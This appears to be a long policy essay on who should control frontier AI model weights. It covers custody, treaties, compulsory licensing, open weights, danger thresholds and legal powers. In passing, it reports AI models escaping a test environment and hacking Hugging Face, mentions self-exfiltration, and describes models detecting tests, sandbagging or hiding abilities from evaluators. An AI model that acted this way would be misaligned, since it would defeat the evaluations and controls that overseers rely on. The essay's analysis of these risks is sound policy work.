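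Access to chips is the incentive throughout the plan. Belfield points out that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the sensitive nuclear goods under export control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. But Belfield accepts that the institutions could take decades to build, and the plan would be much less useful if developers learned to train frontier models with far less computing power.

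*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries other than the United States and China build a frontier model together. These "bridge powers" would pool chips, researchers and data, govern the project collectively and guarantee every member access. The blueprint estimates that the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 percent and the EU 5 percent. It projects that the cost of a leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, which a group of countries could afford but most could not afford alone.

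The blueprint is less convincing on staffing. It finds that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and expresses hope that many would come home. But some have probably built their careers in California and may not want to leave. If the project succeeded, it would add another frontier developer and make its members less dependent on Washington and Beijing, though it would not take custody of anyone else's weights and there would be one more set to protect.

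Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) instead proposes a near-monopoly in which members stop all other frontier training. It bases the proposal on Intelsat, which a group of countries led by the United States founded in 1964 to own a global system of communications satellites. The paper argues that Intelsat is a better comparison than the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN, because AGI would probably have mostly commercial uses.

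Forethought argues that the United States has reason to participate because other countries would share the cost and secure the supply of chips, while it kept control of most decisions. Allies could also press it to join by threatening to withhold essential chipmaking equipment. Forethought admits that such threats look unlikely today and would become plausible mainly if governments believed AGI was close. China could join, but not as a founding member, so it would hold no part of the key. The Chinese government might see little difference between this arrangement and an American project with investors.

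*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, avoids having to choose a custodian by trying to prevent anyone from training the most dangerous models. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations and required approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods.

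People could go on using existing models, so companies and governments would not have to surrender any weights. In that respect the treaty is simpler than international custody, but the leading developers would have to give up most of their future business. Scher and colleagues say the political will for the treaty does not yet exist. They also warn that further progress in AI would make their limits less effective, so there may not be much time to agree on them.

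Some preparation could begin without a treaty. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification methods. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and audit limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier models. Their claim is more plausible for large training runs, which need many chips, than for where model weights are stored.

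### Agreed destruction

Governments might conclude that nobody should have a particular model. *On model weight preservation* argues that if Anthropic discovered that a model was dangerously good at something like designing biological weapons, keeping the weights might be reckless even after a shutdown, since an outsider could steal them or an AI could copy itself out. In that case, it argues, Anthropic should break its promise to preserve the weights.

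Secret sharing can be used to destroy a model if its weights have only ever existed in encrypted form. Under a 2-of-3 scheme, the key is permanently lost once two holders erase their shares. In general, if *k* of *n* holders are needed to rebuild a key, *n* − *k* + 1 of them must erase their shares to destroy the key. For Forethought's nine members that is four, so any four could destroy the model against the wishes of the other five.

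If an unencrypted copy survives anywhere, though, erasing the key does not make the weights inaccessible. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) calls the verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem". Training a frontier model involves many copies on different machines, along with checkpoints, or versions saved at earlier stages. Even if tamper-proof logs recorded every authorised copy, someone could extract the weights by measuring a chip's physical behaviour, such as its power use, and this would be much easier for the developer than for an outside spy.

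An inspector can check whether a single machine holds a copy of the weights, for example by filling its entire memory with random numbers and then reading them all back. If the machine returns all of them, it has no room left for the weights. But inspectors can't check a hard drive they don't know about.

A government that deleted a model would therefore have no way to convince a rival of this. The rival might then keep its own copy as insurance. Barnett, who also worked on the draft treaty, concludes that once such a model exists, inspectors would at least have to monitor what its developer runs and watch for attempts to move the weights. Even this might fail if someone had copied the weights before the monitoring began.

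Custody would be easier to verify if it started before training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping the weights at a few physical sites from the outset, with security that another party can check and that also protects against the developer's own staff. Protection against the most capable states could take many years to build, so governments would need to start work on the sites well before they had a model they might want to destroy.

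## Compulsory licensing and open release

Escrow and international custody keep a powerful model in few hands. Some people would rather distribute it widely, because they think the worst outcome is for one company or government to have sole control of a decisive technology. If dozens of organisations can run the same model, it gives none of them much power over the others. Wide use might also help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do, and let outsiders invent things the developer would never have tried.

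A government can widen access by ordering a developer to share its technology, as governments have done with patents for a century. A developer can also publish its weights voluntarily, which AI companies argued about heatedly in 2026.

### How a compulsory licence works

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, and a compulsory licence lets a particular user go ahead without the owner's consent. The main international rules are in TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. Anyone can apply for a licence, but they must normally try to negotiate with the owner first. Governments can skip the negotiation in an emergency (Moser and Voena, 2012, *Compulsory Licensing*). The licence covers a stated purpose and is not exclusive, so the owner can still use the invention and license it to others. The owner is entitled to "adequate remuneration" and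 can ask a court or another independent authority to review the amount.

Officials can set the payment by asking what a willing owner and a willing user would have agreed on, or they can start from costs. For access to an AI model, a cost-based price *p* per million tokens would be

*p* = *c* + *F*/*Q*,

where *c* is the cost of running the model for a million tokens, *F* is the development cost that the developer may recover, and *Q* is how many millions of tokens it expects to sell. If *c* is $3, *F* is $2 billion and *Q* is 1 billion (all invented figures), the price is $5. The hard part is *F*. If officials leave out failed experiments and abandoned training runs, the developer recovers the cost of its successes only, and has less reason to pay for the next model.

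The TRIPS rules on compulsory licences cover patents, but developers protect weights mainly by keeping them secret. A government that wanted to compel a developer to license its model would probably need a new law or a competition case. It would also have to decide what licensees receive.

| Version | What the developer must do | Likely payment | Can the state reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface licence | Answer licensees' requests on its own servers | A price per token | Yes, by closing accounts |
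| Custody licence | Give approved licensees a copy, under security conditions | A fee, or a share of licensees' revenue | Only if it can find and erase every copy |
| Duty to publish | Release the weights to everyone | Compensation from the state, or nothing | No |

An interface licence changes the least because developers already sell access this way. The order would mainly stop them from refusing a competitor or charging it more, and they could still filter requests and watch for abuse. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have argued for similar rules, borrowed from the regulation of railroads and telephone networks.

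Licensees would still depend on the developer and its government. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, recommend that countries without frontier developers negotiate guarantees of access. They wrote after the June export order against Anthropic. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled two models for everyone. An interface licence would not have helped the users who lost access unless it also bound the US government.

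A custody licence would have helped them, because a hospital network or an allied government with its own copy of the weights could have kept running the model. Microsoft's contractual right to OpenAI's weights is a voluntary version of such a licence. Like full copies in escrow, custody licences increase the risk of theft. If ten licensees each had an independent 2 percent chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 18 percent. No prominent advocate seems to support compulsory custody licences for frontier models or a duty for developers to publish their best weights. The main proposal for compulsory publication covers much smaller models.

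### Competition law as a route to access

European competition law already allows some compulsory licensing. A dominant company may have to supply a competitor if the competitor cannot do without what it is asking for, a refusal would eliminate effective competition, and the company has no good justification for refusing. Where intellectual property is involved, the refusal must also prevent a new product that customers want. In 2004 the European Commission applied these principles when it ordered Microsoft to give competitors the information they needed to make their servers work with Windows. Microsoft considered much of that information a trade secret, so the case is a closer precedent for weights than most patent cases. But Microsoft only had to describe how its programs communicated, and did not have to disclose their source code. An AI developer could similarly argue that it should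 only have to provide access through an interface, without handing over the weights.

The EU's highest court made some of these cases easier for competitors to win in 2025, in a dispute over Google's Android Auto. It held that a competitor doesn't have to prove that access is indispensable if the owner built its platform for other companies to use. Competitors might therefore have to meet the indispensability test for a model that a developer reserves for itself, but not for one it sells through an interface, which would favor developers that keep the most exclusive control.

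American courts have been more reluctant to make companies share with competitors. But in September 2025, a federal judge ordered Google to share parts of its search index and user data with qualified competitors, after finding that it had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. A court would need to make comparable findings against an AI developer to issue a similar order for weights.

Proving dominance would be difficult. Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, considers revenue, tokens processed, downloads and web traffic as measures of market share, and concludes that comparable data for the whole market are hard to get. For instance, a company that downloads an open model and runs it on its own servers adds one download and perhaps no revenue to the developer's total, however heavily it uses the model. Thomas suggests that where shares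 cannot be measured, authorities should assess the state of competition directly. That would still take time. Almost nine years passed between the first complaint against Microsoft over its server information and the court judgment that upheld the Commission's order, long enough for any frontier model to become obsolete.

### Small models made from large ones

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose requiring any developer that releases a frontier model to also release a small "analog" of it within one to three months. The developer would keep the frontier model's weights. The analog would have 0.5 to 5 percent as many parameters and be trained on the same data. The developer would finish it by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one. Anyone could study the analog for flaws, and the developer could apply the findings to the original.

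The idea works only if discoveries carry over from small models to large ones, and Upadhyay and colleagues, who work at the AI company Martian, cite some evidence that they do. In one experiment, researchers gave a model with half a billion parameters a hidden trigger for bad behavior, then found an adjustment to its internal activity that suppressed the behavior. When they translated the adjustment for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, it cut the trigger's success rate from nearly 100 percent to under 5 percent. In another experiment, researchers transferred adjustments from models with 1 or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion.

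These are increases in size of up to eightfold, but the proposal depends on findings carrying over to models 20 to 200 times larger. The cost estimate may also be too low for the largest models. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate $92,759 for an analog with 8 billion parameters, about 0.1 percent of a frontier training budget. An analog of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters would have between 14 billion and 140 billion. At the upper end, it could be quite capable and would need serious safety testing before release.

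Even so, an analog is a cheap way to let outsiders study a secret model. It would do little to spread power, because Upadhyay and colleagues deliberately make it too weak to replace the original commercially.

### German chemistry and Bell's patents

The United States confiscated more than 4,500 chemical patents from German and other enemy owners during the First World War. The Chemical Foundation licensed 727 of them to 326 American firms between 1919 and 1926. The licences were non-exclusive and cost less than the market price, though they brought in nearly $700,000.

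Moser and Voena tested whether this helped American inventors, using nearly 129,000 US patents from 1875 to 1939. These fell into 7,248 narrow subclasses of organic chemistry, of which 336 contained at least one licensed patent. Moser and Voena compared the change in American patenting after the licences in those 336 subclasses with the change in the others. Tariffs and better scientific training affected the whole industry, so they should not distort the comparison. The licensed subclasses gained an extra 0.151 American patents a year, compared with an average of 0.619:

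0.151 / 0.619 ≈ 24 percent.

Moser and Voena summarise their results as a gain of about 20 percent. French inventors, who could not get the licences, showed no such gain. When Moser and Voena counted each patent only in its primary subclass, the gain from having any licence was only 8 percent and could have been due to chance, although each additional licence still had a clear effect.

American firms saw the full benefit only after eight or nine years. The patents had left out much of the practical knowledge. During a court case in 1923, a chemist trained at Yale and Columbia tried to make a gout drug from a confiscated German patent and failed. The chemical company Du Pont gained about four times as much from its own licences as from those of other firms, which suggests that companies learned mostly by making the products themselves.

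Losing the patents does not seem to have discouraged German companies from inventing. Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that compulsory licensing was associated with a 28 percent increase in invention in Germany. The companies may have regarded the confiscation as a wartime exception, though, and AI developers could not assume the same of a permanent licensing law.

The Bell case is closer to a dispute with an AI company, because it involved a dominant domestic firm. The Bell System ran most of the American telephone network, made its own equipment and owned the laboratory that invented the transistor. The government sued to break it up. Under the settlement of January 1956, Bell stayed whole but had to license 7,820 existing patents free of charge, and later ones for reasonable royalties. Before the settlement, it had charged royalties of 1 to 6 percent of a product's net sales price.

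Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured the effect by counting how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's. They matched 4,533 Bell patents with 70,180 others that had the same publication year, technology class and number of citations before 1949. They then estimated

*citations*ᵢₜ = α + βₜ*Bell*ᵢ + *year effect*ₜ + εᵢₜ

for each patent *i* and year *t*. *Bell*ᵢ is 1 for a Bell patent and 0 for any other, and εᵢₜ is what the other terms leave unexplained, so βₜ is the average number of extra citations that a Bell patent received that year. It stayed close to zero until 1954, rose in 1955, when companies could already expect the settlement, and fell back around 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired.

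Citations rose by 17 percent over the first five years. The increase was 32 percent among start-ups and individual inventors, and about 6 percent among large, old companies. None of it came in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. Bell's telephone companies still bought their equipment from Bell's own factories and refused to connect anyone else's phones. In the version published later, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) also found a lasting increase only outside telecommunications.

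Compulsory access to a frontier model would probably follow the same pattern. It could help a start-up that designs drugs or machine parts much more than a company trying to compete with the developer, which would still lack the chips, staff and customers. Bell also had less to lose than an AI company does, because regulators allowed it a set return on its investment. A developer that pays for its next training run out of sales might spend less on that run if it had to license its current model for free.

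### Patents in the atomic energy acts

Congress also allowed compulsory licensing for a dangerous technology, atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 banned patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, and revoked existing ones with compensation. The Atomic Energy Commission could declare patents on other inventions essential to using atomic energy "affected with the public interest" and license them to companies already authorised to do atomic work.

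The 1954 act kept the ban on weapons patents and set stricter terms for civilian licences. An applicant generally had to hold or be seeking an atomic licence. It also had to show that the invention was of primary importance to its work, that this work served the purposes of the act, and that the owner would not offer reasonable terms. The commission set a reasonable royalty for the owner on the advice of a Patent Compensation Board, considering how important the invention was and how much of the research the government had funded. It could also consider what the invention had cost to develop. At first the scheme covered only patents that inventors had applied for before September 1959, but Congress repeatedly extended the deadline.

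Congress was able to spread access to reactor technology while keeping weapons secret because reactors and bombs depended on partly separate inventions. But the same model weights may be able to both design a vaccine and help someone make a pathogen. A licence to use the model through an interface could still allow the first use and block the second, at least imperfectly, but a licence to hold the weights or a duty to publish them would give people both capabilities.

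### How weights differ from patents

A patent owner publishes a description of the invention in return for the right to exclude others, so a compulsory patent licence only gives permission to use what anyone can already read. A compulsory licence to hold model weights would also force the developer to reveal something it had never disclosed.

The licensee would also benefit much sooner. American chemists needed years to learn to use the German patents well, but a company with a copy of the weights and enough chips could use the model's full abilities within days. This speed makes a custody licence more valuable than the patent studies suggest, but also more dangerous, because regulators would have little time to notice a mistake.

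Patent licences are also easier to reverse than transfers of model weights. If a court cancels a patent licence, the former licensee has to stop selling the product, and the owner can sue if it doesn't. A former licensee that had received a model's weights could keep a hidden copy and use it privately. The good results from German chemistry and Bell are therefore much better evidence for interface licences than for handing over weights. An interface licence still lets outsiders build on the technology without the owner's permission, as in those cases, and the state can withdraw the licence.

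### The 2026 case for open weights

Most supporters of open weights want governments to let developers publish, rather than force them to. In July 2026, while US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, Microsoft organised a joint statement in their defense. 235 companies had signed it by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) compares open weights with open-source software, which runs most of the internet. Businesses and universities can adapt an open model instead of training their own, and save expensive frontier models for the problems that need them. They can keep their data on their own machines and change suppliers without losing what they have built. The signatories also consider reliance on a few closed models a safety risk, because those models can fail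 in ways that outsiders cannot detect. They accept that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they believe defenders need models about as capable as those attackers use.

Commercial interests explain some of this. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models. Google and OpenAI also signed, although they keep most of their models closed, and the statement does not commit anyone to publishing anything. Anthropic, which sells closed models, did not sign. Opponents have interests too. Two days before the statement, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, had warned that safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models.

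The signatories got a good example that same month, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so it used open models on its own machines. A program that gave vetted defenders less restricted access to closed models might have worked as well, but Hugging Face needed help immediately.

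Open weights also insure other countries against losing access, because an export order cannot switch off a model that is already on a local server. Woodward and Rogoyski include open weights in their strategy for this reason, but warn that the option is more vulnerable to politics than people commonly assume. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a legal safe harbor for open weights in the United States.

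### The security objection

Amodei replied to the statement on behalf of Anthropic. He opposes a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defense takes years. He wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass mandatory safety tests before release.

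This is the strongest objection to publishing a transformative model. The comparison with open-source software works best where defenders can find a flaw, fix it and send the fix to everyone within days, which nobody can do for the human immune system. The signatories' argument might therefore hold for most cyberattacks but not for pandemics, and a developer that publishes the weights cannot release them for only one purpose.

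Current open models are less capable than the best closed ones, at least at hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski report a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. On a simulated company network that would take an expert about 20 hours to break through, K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. In 41 tests on the software that runs web programs in Chrome, K3 never gained full control of its target, while the best closed models did so in about 20. The assessors had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get those results. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. How long this gap offers any protection depends on how fast open models catch up.

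In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) also opposes a general ban, but criticises the Trump administration for apparently leaving open models out of its voluntary safety reviews. He thinks the government should be able to ban a model that fails a review. He answers the objection that anyone could still download a banned model by arguing that most people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and that US law can reach both.

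K3's size strengthens MacCarthy's point. At four-bit precision, it takes up about 1.4 terabytes, which is easy to store but needs an expensive set of chips to run. A ban would stop most businesses and many amateurs from using a dangerous model, but it would do little against a foreign government or a well-funded criminal group with its own servers. MacCarthy accepts that reaching them would take cooperation with other countries, especially China.

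## Who decides that the threshold has been crossed

Before a government can ban an open model or move a closed one to a new custodian, somebody has to decide that the model is dangerous enough to justify it. If nobody has agreed on a trigger in advance, whoever has the most power at the time will probably decide. The four main candidates for making this decision tend to fail in different ways.

| Trigger | Who decides | What they see | Likely false alarm | Likely miss |
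|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A regulator, using the developer's figures | The number of operations in the training run | A large but harmless model | An efficient model below the line |
| Capability tests | Usually the developer, sometimes with outside evaluators | The model's performance on set tasks | A high score on tasks easier than the real thing | An ability the testers failed to bring out |
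| Classified government benchmark | Officials with security clearances | Scores on secret tasks | A faulty test that outsiders cannot correct | A danger the agency was not looking for |
| Panel or board | Appointed experts or directors | Whatever the developer shows them | An alarming reading of ambiguous evidence | A late decision, or too much trust in the developer |

### Why compute has weakened

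Compute is the easiest trigger to apply. A developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before it starts, and a regulator can check the figure against the number of chips and the length of the run. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

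A training-compute threshold now works less well even as a filter. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above that level. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes post-training. A commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models could still have used more, since Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of them.

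Better training methods explain much of this. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. What took 10²⁶ operations would therefore need, two years later,

10²⁶ / 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴.

If the computation needed to train a model with a given ability keeps falling about tenfold every 15 months, an ability that now takes 10²⁶ operations would fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in about 15 months. It would fall below the 10²⁴ limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in about two and a half years. A cluster of 1,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would take almost eight years to train the model today, but about 80 days after two years of this decline, when training would take about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

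Legislators could lower the threshold every year, but they would have to guess by how much. Using a more direct method, Ho and colleagues estimated a median efficiency gain of nearly tenfold a year, though they call those estimates quite unreliable. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found a 44-fold gain on an older image-recognition task between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. If the yearly gain were 1.7-fold, sixfold or tenfold, the right threshold after three years would be about 5, 216 or 1,000 times lower. A lower threshold would also cover many more harmless models.

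In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers set shared limits using a different measure, pre-training loss. This shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen:

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th of *N* tokens before seeing it. Developers often quote perplexity, which is *e* to the power *L*. A model that always gave the correct token a one-in-eight chance would have a perplexity of 8. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki as saying that publishing OpenAI's own figures would help competitors, but that the industry urgently needed shared safety measures.

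Unlike compute, loss reflects better pre-training methods, but it misses gains from post-training. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would give developers a reason to rely even more on post-training.

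Developers could also game the measure. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it assigned zero probability to some tokens that appeared in the text. Auditors would catch that trick, but they would have to read the training code and data to catch subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on loss would help, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance.

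Models may also reach a fixed limit sooner than the people who set it expect. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A limit set 0.1 below the current loss would take more than four years to reach at the old rate, but less than eight months at the new one.

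### What capability tests miss

Capability tests come much closer to measuring the danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The difference in success rates shows how much the model helps. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use capability thresholds in their safety frameworks.

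A test can only support a threshold if it is hard enough to separate the models on either side. Ho and colleagues model a benchmark score as

*score* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−α(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent, and one more unit of capability takes it to 73 percent. A model already four units above the difficulty scores 98.2 percent, and another unit adds only about one point. The newsletter Understanding AI gives a real example. On MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, the best scores rose from 43.9 percent in 2020 to 90.2 percent in 2025. They could not go much above 93 percent, because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors.

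METR's report on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026), concludes that the abilities most relevant to automated AI research are also getting harder to measure. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, had already warned that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role policymakers expected of them.

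A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. It might refuse a harmful request that it would carry out in ordinary use, or deliberately do badly at a task. Testers can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning, or train it further on the task to see whether its score suddenly jumps. But a clean result is weak evidence if the model could detect that the situation was artificial.

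Some abilities appear only after release, when many more people try the model, connect it to new tools or train it further. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 shows that further training can add a lot. Open weights make this problem worse. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a safety test covers one version of a model, while anyone can make new versions of published weights without testing them. A test used to decide who gets the weights should therefore measure what a skilled team could make the model do, as well as what the finished product does.

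Finally, the developer has an interest in the result. Koessler and colleagues warn that a limit on estimated risk may encourage people to produce artificially low estimates. Under today's company frameworks, a developer whose model crosses a threshold mainly has to add safeguards. If crossing it meant handing over the weights, through nationalization or escrow, the developer could lose its most valuable asset and would have a much stronger reason to test lightly. Company tests that are reliable enough for the present system might then become unreliable.

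### A secret benchmark or a panel of experts

Government testing removes the developer's conflict of interest. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 provided for classified benchmarks for advanced models, according to *Trump order sets AI security benchmarks* (Mullick, 2026). Because the tests are secret, developers cannot train their models on the questions, and officials can include tasks based on weapons designs or software flaws that they could never publish.

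Outsiders cannot find its mistakes either. Researchers could find the faulty questions in MMLU because anyone can read them. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the administration finished its testing framework in August, it would not disclose the contents or who had seen them. In October, as Conner noted, the public still did not know which models the framework covered. Officials who want to use a model, or who dislike its developer, would also have an incentive to find that the model had crossed the threshold. The order concentrates on cybersecurity, so a model could pass and still be dangerous in biology.

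A government could reduce these problems without publishing the questions. It could disclose which dangers the test covers, what score counts as crossing the line and how often repeated tests of the same model give different results. A few outside experts with security clearances could check the rest. The June order gave officials no power to block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). A benchmark that decided who controlled the weights would need much stronger checks.

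A panel of experts can weigh test scores alongside evidence that no single test covers, such as security, internal use and which rivals have a similar model. OpenAI and Microsoft once gave a panel the job of verifying any claim to have reached AGI, but dropped the arrangement before a claim was made. Toh and Jain favour independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, because developers lack outside checks and legislatures are slow.

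The panel would still need access to the company's internal information. Even with deep access to Anthropic, METR found that much of the redacted evidence behind its October assessment had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. A panel facing such evidence might split, and its voting rules would then determine who controls the weights. The developer would keep them if a majority had to declare the threshold crossed, but would lose them if a majority had to declare the model safe.

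### Before training, during internal use or at release

Testing a model just before release may be too late, because the company may already have been using it internally for months. Kaplan's December charts included three models that Anthropic had not released, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, notes that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. Staff could use a model like that to build its successor, or someone could steal it, before a trigger at release had any effect.

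Internal use therefore needs its own trigger. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking what share of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. A rule could require an outside review when AI's share of the research passed a set level. But companies would have to measure that share in the same way, which is difficult when a person and a model work on the same code.

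A trigger before training would protect the weights from the start, but officials would have to act on a forecast and might take over an expensive project that produced an ordinary model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on California's SB 53, describes the general dilemma that acting early can lock in bad policies, while acting late can leave people exposed to serious harm. The law addresses this by making companies disclose evidence about risks and letting the government check it.

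California's SB 53 did not cover an important case in its first year. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, the state said the incident did not meet the law's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Reporting an incident is far less disruptive than transferring custody of the weights, so the threshold for reporting should be low enough to catch near misses.

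### One sharp threshold or several steps

If few models are dangerous, even a fairly accurate test can flag more harmless models than dangerous ones. Suppose 10 of the next 200 frontier models are dangerous, and a test catches 90 percent of those but also flags 10 percent of the harmless ones. It flags 9 dangerous models and 19 harmless ones, so 32 percent of flagged models are dangerous. Requiring a second, independent test of the same accuracy to flag the model too would raise that share to 81 percent, but about two of the ten dangerous models would be missed instead of one.

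What a government should do about a flagged model depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *F* the cost of acting when it is harmless, and *M* the cost of failing to act when it is dangerous. Acting has the lower expected cost if

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

For an audit, *F* is small. If a miss would do 99 times as much harm as a needless audit, officials should order one whenever *p* is above 1 percent. A needless takeover would do far more harm than a needless audit, through lost staff, investment and trust. If it were as harmful as a miss, *p* would have to exceed 50 percent, so the model with a 32 percent chance of being dangerous should be audited but stay with its developer. Someone who thinks a miss would be nine times as harmful as a needless takeover would take over any model with *p* above 10 percent, including this one. People who accept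 the same test may therefore disagree about takeovers because they disagree about *M*.

This is a good reason to prefer several steps over one sharp threshold. Reaching a set level of compute or loss could trigger a report, a worrying test result could trigger outside evaluation and tighter security, and only strong evidence from several sources would change who controls the weights. British nuclear regulation already uses two thresholds. It treats a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access for AI. A model's capability, autonomy, intended use and field of use would each indicate a tier, and the model would be placed in the highest of these, so a low score in one area could not offset a dangerous one in another.

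A single sharp threshold is easier to understand and harder to negotiate away than a series of steps. A developer can dispute each step while it keeps improving the model, and a government can slowly gather powers that no legislature would have granted at once. A model might also pass several steps between tests. The rules should therefore set a deadline for each decision and let officials skip steps when the evidence is strong enough, with a quick review by a court or panel afterwards.

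### How to tell whether a trigger works

Researchers could first test a proposed trigger on past models, using only what people knew at the time. A good trigger for hacking ability, for example, should have fired well before the attack on Hugging Face. They could then publish the trigger's predictions about new models and compare them with what users later made those models do. Separate teams should also reach the same verdict on the same model. If they don't, the result depends too much on who runs the test.

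There are too few frontier models for this record to prove much. If a trigger caught all of the first ten dangerous models, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26 percent, since a trigger with that miss rate would catch all ten about 5 percent of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Researchers would need 59 catches in a row to rule out a miss rate above 5 percent with the same confidence. They can get more cases by training models to hide an ability and asking testers who do not know which models were trained this way to find it. These tests would show whether a trigger can catch the kinds of concealment researchers have thought of, but a more capable model might find others.

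## What a government may lawfully take or command

Even a reliable trigger gives officials no legal power over the weights. In the United States, home to most of the leading developers, that power must come from a statute or the Constitution. The obvious candidate is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic in February 2026. The DPA lets the president command a good deal, but it no longer includes a general power to seize property. The original 1950 act allowed the president to requisition supplies and equipment for fair payment, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953.

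### What the DPA allows

A priority order under the Defense Production Act requires a company to fill the government's order before others. If computing power were short, an AI developer would have to serve the military before its other customers. The government pays for what it orders, and the act protects the company from lawsuits by customers whose orders are delayed as a result. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this power as well established. Rozenshtein, a law professor, later filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, though the article gives both sides' arguments.

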